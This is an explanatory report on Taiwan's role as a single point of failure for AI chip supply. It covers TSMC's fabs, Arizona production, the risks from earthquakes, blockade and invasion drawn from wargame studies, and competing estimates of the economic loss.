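# Hsinchu as a single point of failure for the world's AI chip supply

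## What AI chip supply depends on in Hsinchu and the rest of Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), headquartered in the city of Hsinchu on Taiwan's north-west coast, is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. Its fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, produce most of the world's AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system because nothing can replace it before stocks run out. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the world economy's "single biggest point of single failure" is that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips. Mickle reported the remark in the New York Times article *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* and called the figure a slight overstatement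 of industry estimates.

Bessent was referring to the whole island. People also say "Hsinchu" to mean all of Taiwan's chipmaking, much as "Detroit" can mean the whole American car industry. But the city, the island and the company are distinct, and making a single accelerator involves all three.

### From design to server

Nvidia's GB300 is a useful example because TSMC now makes some of its processors in the United States as well as in Taiwan. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip but owns no fabs. Its engineers work from process design kits, which are files from the foundry that specify what a given manufacturing process can build. TSMC had issued around 4,000 of these kits by the end of 2025. Engineers would have to redo much of the work to move a design from a TSMC process to a Samsung or Intel fab.

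The fab then builds the circuits on wafers, silicon discs that each carry many chips. This takes about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and a wafer spends months in the plant. The GB300's processors use a 4-nanometre process, a refinement of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. (The numbers are names for process generations, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.) Much of TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity is at one site, Fab 18 in Tainan, about 200 kilometres south of Hsinchu.

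An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, chiefly in South Korea. Advanced packaging connects the processor to this memory. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS, a plant places the processors and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and then mounts the whole assembly on a base. The processor cannot be used for AI until this is done. TSMC ran 11 advanced packaging facilities in mid-2026, all in Taiwan.

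The last step is assembling the packaged accelerators into servers. In *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Asustek and Wistron among the Taiwanese companies behind the AI industry. Server assembly is the step least tied to Taiwan, since Hon Hai, for example, also has plants in Mexico and the United States.

AI chip supply also depends on a few companies other than TSMC. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory. C.C. Wei of TSMC said in June 2026 that the company was short of chipmaking equipment.

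### What is in Hsinchu and what is elsewhere

In its annual report for 2025, TSMC lists the addresses of all its plants in Taiwan. The table below shows those addresses, along with the processes that Tom's Hardware reported for the newer fabs.

| Place | Wafer fabs | Advanced packaging plants | Newest process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 2, 3, 5, 8, 12A, 12B, 20 | 1 | 2 nm (Fab 20) |
| Longtan, Taoyuan | none | 3 | |
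| Zhunan, Miaoli | none | 6 | |
| Taichung | 15A, 15B; Fab 25 in construction | 5 | 1.4 nm planned (Fab 25) |
| Chiayi | none | 7 | |
| Tainan | 6, 14A, 14B, 18A, 18B | 2, 8 | 3 nm (Fab 18) |
| Kaohsiung | 22 | none | 2 nm (Fab 22) |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 21 | planned | 4 nm; 3 nm due in 2027 |

TSMC's own list of fabs suggests that the chips that matter most to AI are made mostly south of Hsinchu, although Mickle writes that Taiwan's chipmaking is "mainly in Hsinchu". TSMC counts six "Gigafabs", its term for sites that can process more than 100,000 large wafers a month, and only two of them (Fabs 12 and 20) are in Hsinchu. Four of the city's other fabs are old plants that process smaller wafers.

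TSMC said on its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre families together made up 63% of wafer revenue. The 2-nanometre process, which Hsinchu shares with Kaohsiung, made up 3%. These figures include phone chips, and the 5-nanometre family includes Arizona's output, so they are only a rough proxy for each site's share of accelerator supply. Still, the gap is large enough that Tainan probably accounts for more of today's supply than Hsinchu does.

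Hsinchu's part will grow as TSMC expands capacity for its 2-nanometre process and a variant called A16, which it plans to raise by 70% a year through 2028, Tom's Hardware reports. But Kaohsiung is due to have four production phases for these chips and Hsinchu two. According to Tom's Hardware, one reason to start up both sites at once is that an earthquake or a power failure at one would leave the other running.

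Only Hsinchu has TSMC's head office and Global R&D Center. TSMC develops new processes and packaging methods centrally and leaves the individual fabs to improve them. Losing the research centre would have little effect on this year's accelerators but would delay the generations after them.

### Why the quoted shares differ

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that Taiwan had 62% of production capacity for the most advanced logic chips as of 2024. That is far below Bessent's 97% and Mickle's 90% of "high-end" chips, but much of the gap exists because the figures count different things. Bloomberg's includes advanced fabs owned by Samsung and Intel, whether or not outside customers want to use them. By the same measure, Taiwan had 31% of capacity for less advanced chips.

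Neither Mickle nor Bessent defined "high-end", and the narrower the class, the higher Taiwan's share. Intel has more than 70% of the PC processor market, according to Bloomberg, and a count of all advanced logic includes the fabs that make those processors. A count of only the chips that Apple, Nvidia and AMD order from outside manufacturers would exclude most of those fabs.

Estimates of TSMC's market share differ for similar reasons. Bloomberg gives TSMC 70% of the world's foundry revenue. TSMC's own figure for 2025 is 40%, because it counts its share of what it calls "Foundry 2.0", a wider market that also includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that make their own chips, except memory makers. Both figures include TSMC's plants outside Taiwan.

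The share for AI accelerators is probably closer to 90% than to 62%, since the largest designers all rely on TSMC and most of TSMC's advanced fabs are in Taiwan. None of these numbers measures that share directly.

### How far production has moved to Arizona

TSMC's largest project outside Taiwan is in Phoenix, where one fab is in production. It began making 4-nanometre chips in volume at the end of 2024, and TSMC is raising its capacity 1.8-fold in 2026. Apple is a large customer, as AppleInsider reports in *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

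TSMC's other Arizona fabs are at earlier stages. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that equipment would start to enter the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027, and that site preparation for the fourth had begun. TSMC aims to produce 3-nanometre chips in volume at the second fab in the second half of 2027. It broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, 2026, but has not announced a production date for it, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026).

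Chip packaging in Arizona lags behind chip production. Saleem's *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026) reported in July that the GB300 processors made there were still being flown to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to build its own packaging plants in Arizona, and in June it signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity there (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). In December, EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) still listed the packaging plants as planned, along with six to more than ten logic fabs and a research centre.

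The $265 billion includes $100 billion that Wei announced in July. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, which had 13 of the 25 fabs and packaging plants the company was building in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). Mickle also describes an unofficial Taiwanese government rule that TSMC must introduce its most advanced technology on the island first. If the rule holds, Arizona's technology will stay some way behind Taiwan's, however many fabs are built there.

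### Three tests for a single point of failure

The definition at the start of this section depends on the share of supply that a part provides, the time it takes to find a substitute, and the size of stocks. Here it is applied to the supply of new accelerators. Accelerators already in data centres would keep working if that supply stopped.

If buyers hold stocks equal to *K* months of normal use, lose a share *s* of their supply, and keep using chips at the old rate, the stocks fill the gap for *K*/*s* months. The part is a single point of failure if *s* is close to 1 and *K*/*s* is shorter than the time it takes to get a substitute. If *s* is small, supply shrinks but does not stop.

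The best public evidence on chip stocks is thin. Mickle describes a confidential report that the consultancy McKinsey wrote for the US Semiconductor Industry Association in 2022. It found that many of the biggest US technology companies had enough chips for several months. That finding covers chips of all kinds, and accelerator stocks may well be smaller now that demand exceeds what TSMC can make. If "several" means three, stocks would last 3.3 months if 90% of supply were lost, and 4.8 months if 62% were lost.

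Building substitute capacity takes years. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and bringing it to full production takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Copying an existing process should be quicker because the development is already done, but it still took TSMC at least four years in Arizona. TSMC announced that project in 2020 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. An emergency programme might be faster, but stocks would have to be roughly ten times as large as the three months assumed here, or more, to cover even four years.

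Hsinchu fails the first test, at least for today's accelerators, because most of the relevant wafer capacity and nearly all the packaging plants are elsewhere. TSMC's large fabs share process recipes and a central control system, which makes it easier to shift production between them, but the other fabs have little spare capacity. Losing Hsinchu would cause a serious shortage and set back the development of future processes, but Tainan would still produce accelerators.

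Taiwan as a whole meets all three tests, because its share is high on any of the counts above, stocks last months and substitutes take years. The Arizona fab does not change this for AI as long as the accelerators it makes need packaging in Taiwan. Most of TSMC's chemical suppliers have added to the concentration by putting their new operations close to its main plants. TSMC counts this as a reduction in supply risk. It does reduce the risk of everyday delays, but it increases the risk from an event that cuts off the whole island.

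TSMC also meets the tests for a single point of failure, because its rivals could not take over its orders in time. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's most advanced fab at around 40,000 wafers a month, and expects TSMC's 2-nanometre lines alone to reach about 90,000 by the end of 2026. Samsung aims to catch up within ten years, which TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, calls "a pipe dream". Wei is not neutral, but customers have mostly behaved as if they agreed with him. They would also have to redesign their chips before either rival could make them.

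The term "single point of failure" thus fits both TSMC and Taiwan: no other producer can replace TSMC, and a single event in Taiwan could affect almost all of the company's advanced production. TSMC will depend on the island for AI accelerators until they can be finished in Arizona without being sent across the Pacific.

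## How an earthquake, a blockade or an invasion would stop production

If an earthquake, a blockade or an invasion stopped Taiwan's chipmaking, the recovery time would depend on what TSMC had to replace. An earthquake ruins the wafers in the machines when the shaking starts, and TSMC can replace those in weeks or months. A blockade would leave the fabs standing but cut off the fuel that powers them, so production would not resume until some time after ships returned. An invasion could destroy the fabs or drive away the engineers who run them, and rebuilding would take years.

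### Earthquakes

On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the largest in the region for 25 years, struck off Hualien, on the opposite side of the island from TSMC's fabs. Taiwan measures how hard the ground shakes at a particular place on an intensity scale that goes up to 7. The intensity was 5 in Hsinchu, Longtan and Zhunan and 4 in Taichung and Tainan, according to a summary of TSMC's filing by the investing platform Moomoo.

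TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within 10 hours of the earthquake and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). Newer plants such as Fab 18 in Tainan had more than 80% working within 10 hours, according to Chen and Lin's *TSMC to recognize earthquake damage losses of NT$3 billion in 2Q24* (2024). The power stayed on, the buildings remained structurally sound, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines were undamaged. TSMC scrapped some wafers and lost about NT$3 billion (US$92 million) after insurance.

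The earthquake of January 21, 2025 had a magnitude of 6.4, so it released about a sixteenth as much energy, but it was much nearer to Tainan and cost TSMC more. The loss was NT$5.3 billion after insurance, according to TSMC's *January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake* (2025). There was again no structural damage, and Fab 18 was fully running two days later.

TSMC said only that it had scrapped "a certain number" of wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) cites Taiwanese press reports based on unnamed supply-chain sources. These sources estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 wafers or more were damaged at Fab 18, and over 30,000 at Fab 14, an older Tainan plant that makes less advanced chips. If each site processes 100,000 wafers a month, the threshold for a Gigafab, 30,000 wafers is about nine days of output.

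These two earthquakes suggest that a moderate earthquake close to the fabs can do more harm than a much bigger one across the island, though two is a small sample and the larger loss, in 2025, includes the effects of several aftershocks. Neither earthquake seriously threatened supply. The 2025 loss was under 2% of TSMC's revenue for that month, and the company did not change its outlook for the year.

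Neither earthquake showed what would happen if a large fault ruptured close to Hsinchu. That nearly happened in 1935, when an earthquake of about magnitude 7 between Hsinchu and Taichung killed more than 3,000 people. But the faults around Tainan may matter more for today's AI accelerators. In the Taipei Times article *High-risk faults lie beneath Chianan*, a former head of Taiwan's weather bureau names four faults in the Chianan Plain, near the Tainan fabs, that seismologists have long considered potentially hazardous. According to the same article, even the long-term probability of an earthquake can be difficult to calculate.

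TSMC also had electricity throughout both recoveries. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) acknowledges that outages and voltage dips on the public grid have interrupted the company's operations, and that it could lose important customers after a prolonged disruption. TSMC has been anchoring its machines more securely and improving the seismic isolation of its plants, and it builds these improvements into new fabs. If a stronger earthquake wrecked extreme-ultraviolet machines, TSMC would have to wait for ASML to build replacements, and equipment is already in short supply.

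An earthquake mainly threatens one cluster of fabs at a time, while a blockade would affect both Hsinchu and Tainan at once. The two cities are far enough apart that an earthquake near one would probably leave the other with damage of a kind TSMC has repaired within days before.

### Blockade

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 wargames of a blockade of Taiwan set in 2028, which Cancian and colleagues ran at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 21 of the games, the staff fixed in advance how far each side would escalate and then played 20 one-week turns. China had four possible levels of escalation, as did Taiwan and the United States. China's ranged from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on Taiwan and US forces. In the other five games, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, chose their own level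 of escalation over three to five weeks.

For each week, CSIS estimated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and industry. Fuel is the weak point. Taiwan imports roughly 98% of its energy, according to *Power Under Pressure* (2025), the record of an event at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank.

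The materials for making chips are a smaller problem because they are neither heavy nor bulky. Cancian expects that aircraft could bring them in and take finished chips out if China let the planes through. Hazardous chemicals and gases would have to travel on military aircraft or on civilian aircraft with waivers. Aircraft should also be able to bring in memory chips from South Korea and the processors that TSMC already flies in from Arizona for packaging. But no airlift could carry enough fuel to run the economy, and natural gas is nearly impossible to move by air.

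CSIS began by calculating what would happen if nothing at all got through. Taiwan had stocks of 12 days of natural gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil, but it burns very little oil for electricity. The steps are as follows:

- In week 3 the gas is gone and electricity falls to 73% of normal. The government rations power, and chip plants carry on as before while other manufacturing drops by half.
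- In week 9 the coal is gone and electricity falls to 24%. Chip production stops, along with virtually all other manufacturing.
- In week 21 the oil is gone as well, and electricity falls to 17%. Only emergency services still have a regular supply.

The fabs keep running until week 9 because CSIS assumed that the government would put them ahead of most other users until the shortage threatened people's health and safety. In the model, when total electricity falls to 40% of normal, chip and electronics plants get 56% of their usual supply. At 20%, they get 8%, and nearly all production ends. A real government might cut them off sooner. At the FDD event, FDD president Cliff May described the choice as between powering industry and powering hospitals, schools and homes.

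Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) quotes a fall to 20% of normal electricity. Cancian gives that figure for an island supplied only by airlift, but in the calculation with no imports, electricity also falls close to 20% in week 9.

Nine weeks is probably too long now, because CSIS assumed that Taiwan's last nuclear plant was still running. Taiwan shut it down in May 2025, removing about 6% of the island's generating capacity. Without it, the week 9 figure would be closer to 18% than 24%. CSIS also tried a version with no nuclear power, less coal, more gas and more renewables. In that version, the shortage became severe in week 3, when chip output was down by half, and most economic activity had stopped by week 7.

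Singleton and Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies thought a blockade could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks. Fox News, reporting on their study, put gas at half of Taiwan's power supply and coal at about 30%. They also pointed out that the three main gas terminals and the coal port at Taichung are all on the west coast, within range of Chinese missiles.

CSIS found that with two more weeks of fuel in stock and strict rationing from the start, chip output would not fall by half until week 12, and the general shutdown would not come until week 18.

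In the games, some cargo always got through, and the amount depended mostly on who was fighting. The table shows electricity as a percentage of normal output or of demand after rationing. The last row comes from CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) and the others from Cancian.

| China's action | Response | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's forces stay in home waters | Below 50% from week 9 |
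| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's military attacks the boarders | Lowest point 61%, normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's forces stay in home waters | About 30% from week 8 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's military fights back | About 80% for six weeks, a third by week 10 |
| Submarines and mines | US forces join in | 100% from week 7 |
| Open attacks on ships at sea | US and Taiwanese warships escort convoys | As low as 35%, later back to 100% |

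In the first of these games, only 13% of merchant ships reached Taiwan, even though nobody fired a shot. When Taiwan faced submarines and mines without US help, electricity supply settled at around a third of demand, which would cut the fabs' power by well over 40%. When US forces joined in, the fabs would have had, at worst, some weeks of reduced power. US intervention therefore matters more for chip supply than the kind of blockade China chooses, at least as long as China does not attack the power grid.

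A blockade might also lead to attacks on Taiwan's power grid. Two of the five CSIS war games in which players set their own limits grew into general war, with missiles hitting the Chinese mainland, Guam and Japan. CSIS used Russia's strikes in Ukraine and American strikes in Iraq in 1991 to model attacks on the grid, and Taiwan's electricity supply fell to some of its lowest levels in the games that included them.

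The games cannot show how long a blockade would last. CSIS named no winners, because the outcome depends on which government gives in first. China would have a reason to let some trade continue, since its own factories build Taiwanese chips into cars and appliances. If it did, chips might still reach Chinese factories while other buyers faced shortages.

Suppose the fabs stop in week 9 and the blockade ends after week 20. The fabs would be idle for 12 weeks, or a little under three months. The stocks assumed in the previous section would last 3.3 months if 90% of supply disappeared, so they would barely last through the stoppage itself. But if the shutdown had spoiled the wafers in process, TSMC would have to restart months of work from bare silicon, and stocks would run out well before the new chips arrived. A fab with enough warning to shut down in good order might save much of its unfinished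 work, so a planned power cut would do less harm than a sudden one.

### Invasion

*Wargaming A Chinese Invasion* (Cancian, 2023) reports on 24 runs of a CSIS wargame in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. Three runs used the assumptions the researchers thought most likely, and the other 21 used variations on them. The researchers based the rules on past operations and weapons data. For example, they worked out how many troops China could land by studying Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands.

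Each run began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. The Chinese navy then surrounded the island, and tens of thousands of soldiers crossed the strait. Under the most likely assumptions, the invasion soon faltered because Taiwan's army contained the landing while US submarines, bombers and fighters, often with Japanese help, crippled the landing fleet. Taiwan remained autonomous in most of the 24 runs.

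Cancian lists four conditions for that result:

- Taiwan's ground forces must hold the line against the landing.
- Taiwan must have its weapons before the war starts, because China could isolate the island for weeks or months, and US forces must join the fighting quickly.
- The United States must be able to fight from its bases in Japan.
- It must also be able to strike the Chinese fleet rapidly and in large numbers from beyond the reach of China's defences.

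All four assume that Taiwan does not surrender before help arrives.

Losses were heavy on every side. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. In three weeks it suffered about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. China lost the core of its amphibious force, and tens of thousands of its soldiers became prisoners.

These games tracked ships, aircraft, troops and territory, and did not estimate chip supply. Even the runs that Taiwan survived left it with a damaged economy "on an island without electricity and basic services". *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian and Heginbotham's summary of the same project, calls the economy "devastated". No fab can run in those conditions. Fuel stocks could delay a shutdown for weeks in a blockade, but for much less time in an invasion, which would also largely close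 the air route for chemicals and finished chips. Production would therefore stop whichever side won, though the military result would determine who controlled the fabs afterwards and what state they were in.

### Whether an occupier could run the fabs

Nobody can confidently predict whether the fabs would survive the fighting. They stand along the west coast, which faces China. An earthquake in January 2025 did no structural damage to the fabs but appears to have ruined tens of thousands of wafers, so nearby explosions could plausibly disable machines even without a direct hit.

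Taiwan might also disable the plants itself to keep them from China. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that threatening to blow up the plants would deter an invasion, since China wants Taiwan for political reasons that matter more to it than chips. Carrying out the threat could damage Taiwanese morale and give the United States less reason to help.

Yadav and Reason find quiet sabotage more credible. One possible target is the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry a circuit design onto the wafer. Chen Ming-tong, as head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that even if China got hold of the golden hen, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs". Evacuating the most important engineers would also deny China the use of the fabs, but Yadav and Reason think an evacuation is unlikely because someone would have to identify the people TSMC could not replace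 and get them out in the middle of a war.

Defense Priorities, a US think tank that opposes a commitment to defend Taiwan, argues that fabs captured intact would still be useless to China. An occupier would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers, in an industry already short of skilled workers. It would also need steady supplies from the United States and its allies, who could cut them off. The group uses this argument to show that the fabs are not worth a war, so it has a reason to play down what China might gain. But its point that the fabs depend on ASML is hard to dispute. Yadav and Reason also accept it and add that the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff.

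The two analyses differ on how long foreign governments would hold out. Defense Priorities treats the loss of supplies as enough to prevent sustained production. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could keep them up, given the economic damage to everyone involved. That doubt seems more justified for broad trade sanctions than for restrictions on lithography machines. Export controls already stop ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and keeping up an existing ban on one product is much easier than giving up most trade with a country of China's size.

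An occupier that won over enough staff could perhaps restart some less advanced lines. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, although Defense Priorities describes the process as slow and unsuited to large volumes. The lines that make AI accelerators would be harder to keep running because they need parts and service that only ASML and a few other foreign companies provide.

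Even a successful restart might do little to help the companies that buy most accelerators today. China could keep the output for itself, and the United States might forbid its companies to buy it. Those buyers would then have to wait for new fabs elsewhere. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took at least four years, even though the company's Taiwanese fabs, engineers and Hsinchu research centre were all still working.

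## Estimates of the economic loss

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in its first year, or 10.2% of world GDP, and that a year-long blockade would cost 5%. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reprints the estimate with its method. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics revised the figures to $10.6 trillion, or 9.6%, for a war and 5.3% for a blockade. The war figure rose in dollars but fell as a share of GDP because the world economy had grown.

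The table shows the estimated fall in GDP in the first year, in per cent.

| | War (2024 estimate) | War (2026 estimate) | Blockade (2024 estimate) | Blockade (2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 10.2 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Taiwan | 40 | 40 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| China | 16.7 | 11 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| United States | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

In the 2026 war scenario, South Korea loses 23% of its GDP and Japan 14.7%, because both are close to the fighting and depend heavily on the electronics trade. Bloomberg assumed Taiwan's 40% loss based on losses in other modern wars, rather than calculating it with the model.

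The figure for China has changed the most. In June, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reported newer Bloomberg estimates that the world economy would shrink by more than 8% and Germany's by about 14%, roughly twice the loss of the United States or China. China's loss would therefore be about 7%, less than half the 2024 figure. The 2024 article argued that every side would lose so much in a war that all had a strong incentive to avoid it. On the newer estimates, that incentive is weaker for China, which would lose about as large a share of its economy as the United States.

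### How Bloomberg reached $10.6 trillion

The model has three channels: the chip shortage, trade and financial markets.

For the chip shortage, Bloomberg assumed that all of Taiwan's production capacity would be lost, which is 62% of the total for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. Bloomberg also assumed that manufacturers' output falls in proportion to their chip supply. Supply-chain specialists call a part like a chip a "golden screw", because production stops without it however little it costs. Under these assumptions, a blockade cuts output by 60% for advanced electronics such as smartphones and by 30% for industries that use older chips, such as cars and home electronics.

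The cuts are deeper in a war because China, which has 32% of the world's capacity for older types of chips, would also stop exporting them. Adding that to Taiwan's 31% gives 63%, close to the 65% fall that Bloomberg used for cars and home electronics outside China. The fall for advanced electronics outside China is 75% rather than 62% because of export controls, disrupted shipping and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging. China keeps its own chips and has a shortfall of only 30%, which probably explains much of the drop in its estimated loss since 2024.

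Bloomberg modelled only the whole island, but the same rule gives a rough estimate for Hsinchu alone. If the city had a quarter of Taiwan's most advanced capacity, losing it would cut world supply by about 16%, compared with 62% for all of Taiwan.

Bloomberg next used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace the damage to other industries. A car plant that stops production, for example, also stops buying metal.

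In the trade channel, a war cuts trade between the United States and China to zero. US allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China retaliates. Ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia also lose capacity. In a blockade, the United States and China impose 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and the allies' tariffs are 25%.

A chip shortage and a loss of export orders can hit an industry at the same time, and Bloomberg counted only the larger shock for each industry. Suppose a country's car industry would lose 65% of its output for lack of chips and 20% for lack of export orders. The model uses 65%, not 85%, because adding the two would count the same lost cars twice. Ending the chip shortage would not recover the whole 65%, because the missing export orders would still hold output down by 20%.

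Bloomberg used a separate statistical model for financial markets, based on how past shocks spread between economies. Its input is a jump in the VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect US share prices to move. Bloomberg assumed a jump of five standard deviations in a war, similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and two in a blockade.

### How much of the loss comes directly from chips

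Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion a year. (Value added is what an industry's output is worth minus what it paid for materials and parts, and these amounts add up to GDP.) That puts a ceiling on the direct loss in a war:

- If all of these industries lost 75% of their output, the loss would be about $4.5 trillion.
- If they all lost 65%, it would be about $3.9 trillion.
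- China's factories lose only 30%, so the real figure is lower. If China had a third of this output and the rest of the world lost 70%, the direct loss would be about $3.4 trillion.

At least $6 trillion of the $10.6 trillion must therefore come from spillovers to other industries, trade and financial markets.

Bloomberg's extreme case suggests that the spillovers are large. If all production stopped in industries that depend on chips, the loss in a war would exceed 15% of world GDP, or about $16.5 trillion. The direct loss could not exceed $6 trillion. If it started at $3.4 trillion, as in the example above, it would rise by $2.6 trillion while the total rose by about $6 trillion. Each extra dollar of lost output in chip-using industries would then cost the world economy about $2.30. This multiplier affects the total as much as Taiwan's share of chip capacity does, and it is much harder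 to check.

*Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) models trade in materials and parts among 87 economies with 50 industries each. In the model, simultaneously closing the Strait of Malacca, the Korea Strait and the corridor between Taiwan and the Philippine island of Luzon reduces world GDP by only about 0.4%. This estimate excludes the effect of a chip shortage, because Taiwan's chips leave by air in the model.

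That result is not directly comparable with Bloomberg's 5.3% for a blockade. Veetil and Vemmarath left out finished goods, sanctions and financial panic, and they assumed that ships could take longer routes and buyers could find other suppliers. But the gap is so wide that lost shipping probably accounts for only a small part of the cost of a blockade.

It also helps explain a disagreement over whether a Taiwan crisis would do more economic damage than closing the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed in early 2026. In the same model, closing Hormuz alone costs about 2.8% of world GDP, seven times as much as closing the three Asian passages. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that a Taiwan crisis would be worse, because companies cannot easily stockpile chips or switch to new ones. A new chip can require them to redesign software and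 have the product certified again. The two rankings are compatible because the model assumes that chips keep leaving Taiwan, while the Chatham House paper assumes that they stop.

### Testing the assumptions

Bloomberg estimated losses over a full year in every scenario, mainly for simplicity and comparability. It thought a war would more plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end well before a year had passed. A year is therefore probably too long for a blockade that leaves the fabs intact. A quarter of the year's loss would be about $1.5 trillion, but a three-month blockade would cost more than that because idle fabs could need months to resume exports. A year may be too short for a war that destroys the fabs, because rebuilding takes several years and a first-year figure leaves out later losses.

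Bloomberg also did not account for stockpiles, and expected chip inventories to run out within weeks. Three months of normal use is 25% of a year's supply, so a stockpile of that size would reduce a 62% shortfall over the year to 37%, while one month's stock would reduce it only to 54%. Smaller manufacturers may hold much less than the several months' worth that Mickle reports for big US technology companies.

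The model assumes that output falls in proportion to chip supply, but the actual fall could be larger or smaller. It cuts car production by 30% in a blockade because it uses Taiwan's share of all less advanced chips, while Bloomberg's own industry analysts estimate that Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips carmakers use. Carmakers could also buy many of the older types from other countries.

Even so, 30% is not obviously too high. A car cannot be finished if even one chip is missing, and during the much milder chip shortage of 2021, car production fell by about 13% on average in Europe, nearly 20% in Germany and over 25% in Italy, according to Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*.

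Personal computers would probably do better than the rule implies. Bloomberg's analysts expected smartphone sales to fall by as much as 80%, but PC revenue to fall by 30% to 40%, because Intel makes many of its own processors. Those figures do not include the effects of trade embargoes.

The model also spreads the shortage evenly among buyers outside China, which governments might not allow. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. They were confident that their economies would cope, until the delegates representing Taiwan and the United States said the US would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on American military support. If that happened, Europe's loss would be larger than the model implies and America's smaller.

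These figures are estimates for hypothetical scenarios, not forecasts. Bloomberg gave both war and a total blockade a low probability, and considered heightened tension the most likely of its five scenarios. Heightened tension would cost the world 0.2% of GDP in the first year, or about $220 billion. A war with a probability of only about 2% would have an expected cost of the same amount.

### Why other estimates differ

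McKinsey's confidential 2022 report for the US chip industry gave much higher losses. According to Mickle, it estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States 11% of its economic output ($2.5 trillion) and China 16% ($2.8 trillion), and called this the largest economic crisis since the Great Depression. Their combined loss of $5.3 trillion is almost as much as the whole world loses in Bloomberg's blockade scenario. The US percentage is more than three times Bloomberg's.

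The reason for the gap is uncertain because the report is confidential. McKinsey linked roughly $10 trillion of world GDP to Taiwan, while Bloomberg counted less than $6 trillion for all industries that use chips directly, wherever the chips come from, so McKinsey probably included many more activities further along the supply chain.

The Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP, 2023) put the loss from a blockade much lower, at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world GDP. It counted only losses that come through trade. It assumed that countries would lose 40% of their trade with Taiwan and 15% to 20% of their trade with China, after rerouting what they could, and that each loss of trade equal to 1% of a country's GDP would reduce output by 1.25%.

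Taiwan's own loss shows how the method works. Its trade equals 79% of its GDP, so losing 40% of that trade removes 31.6% of GDP. Multiplying by 1.25 gives 39.5%, which matches IEP's figure of almost 40%. Bloomberg estimates that Taiwan would lose only 12.5% of its GDP in a blockade.

For the United States, by contrast, IEP estimates a smaller loss than Bloomberg, just under 1% of GDP against 3.2%. Trade with Taiwan is small compared with the American economy, and IEP's method gives a dollar of missing chips the same effect as a dollar of missing clothing. It leaves out the way a missing chip can halt production of goods worth far more than the chip. That omission is probably the main reason IEP's world total is less than half of Bloomberg's.

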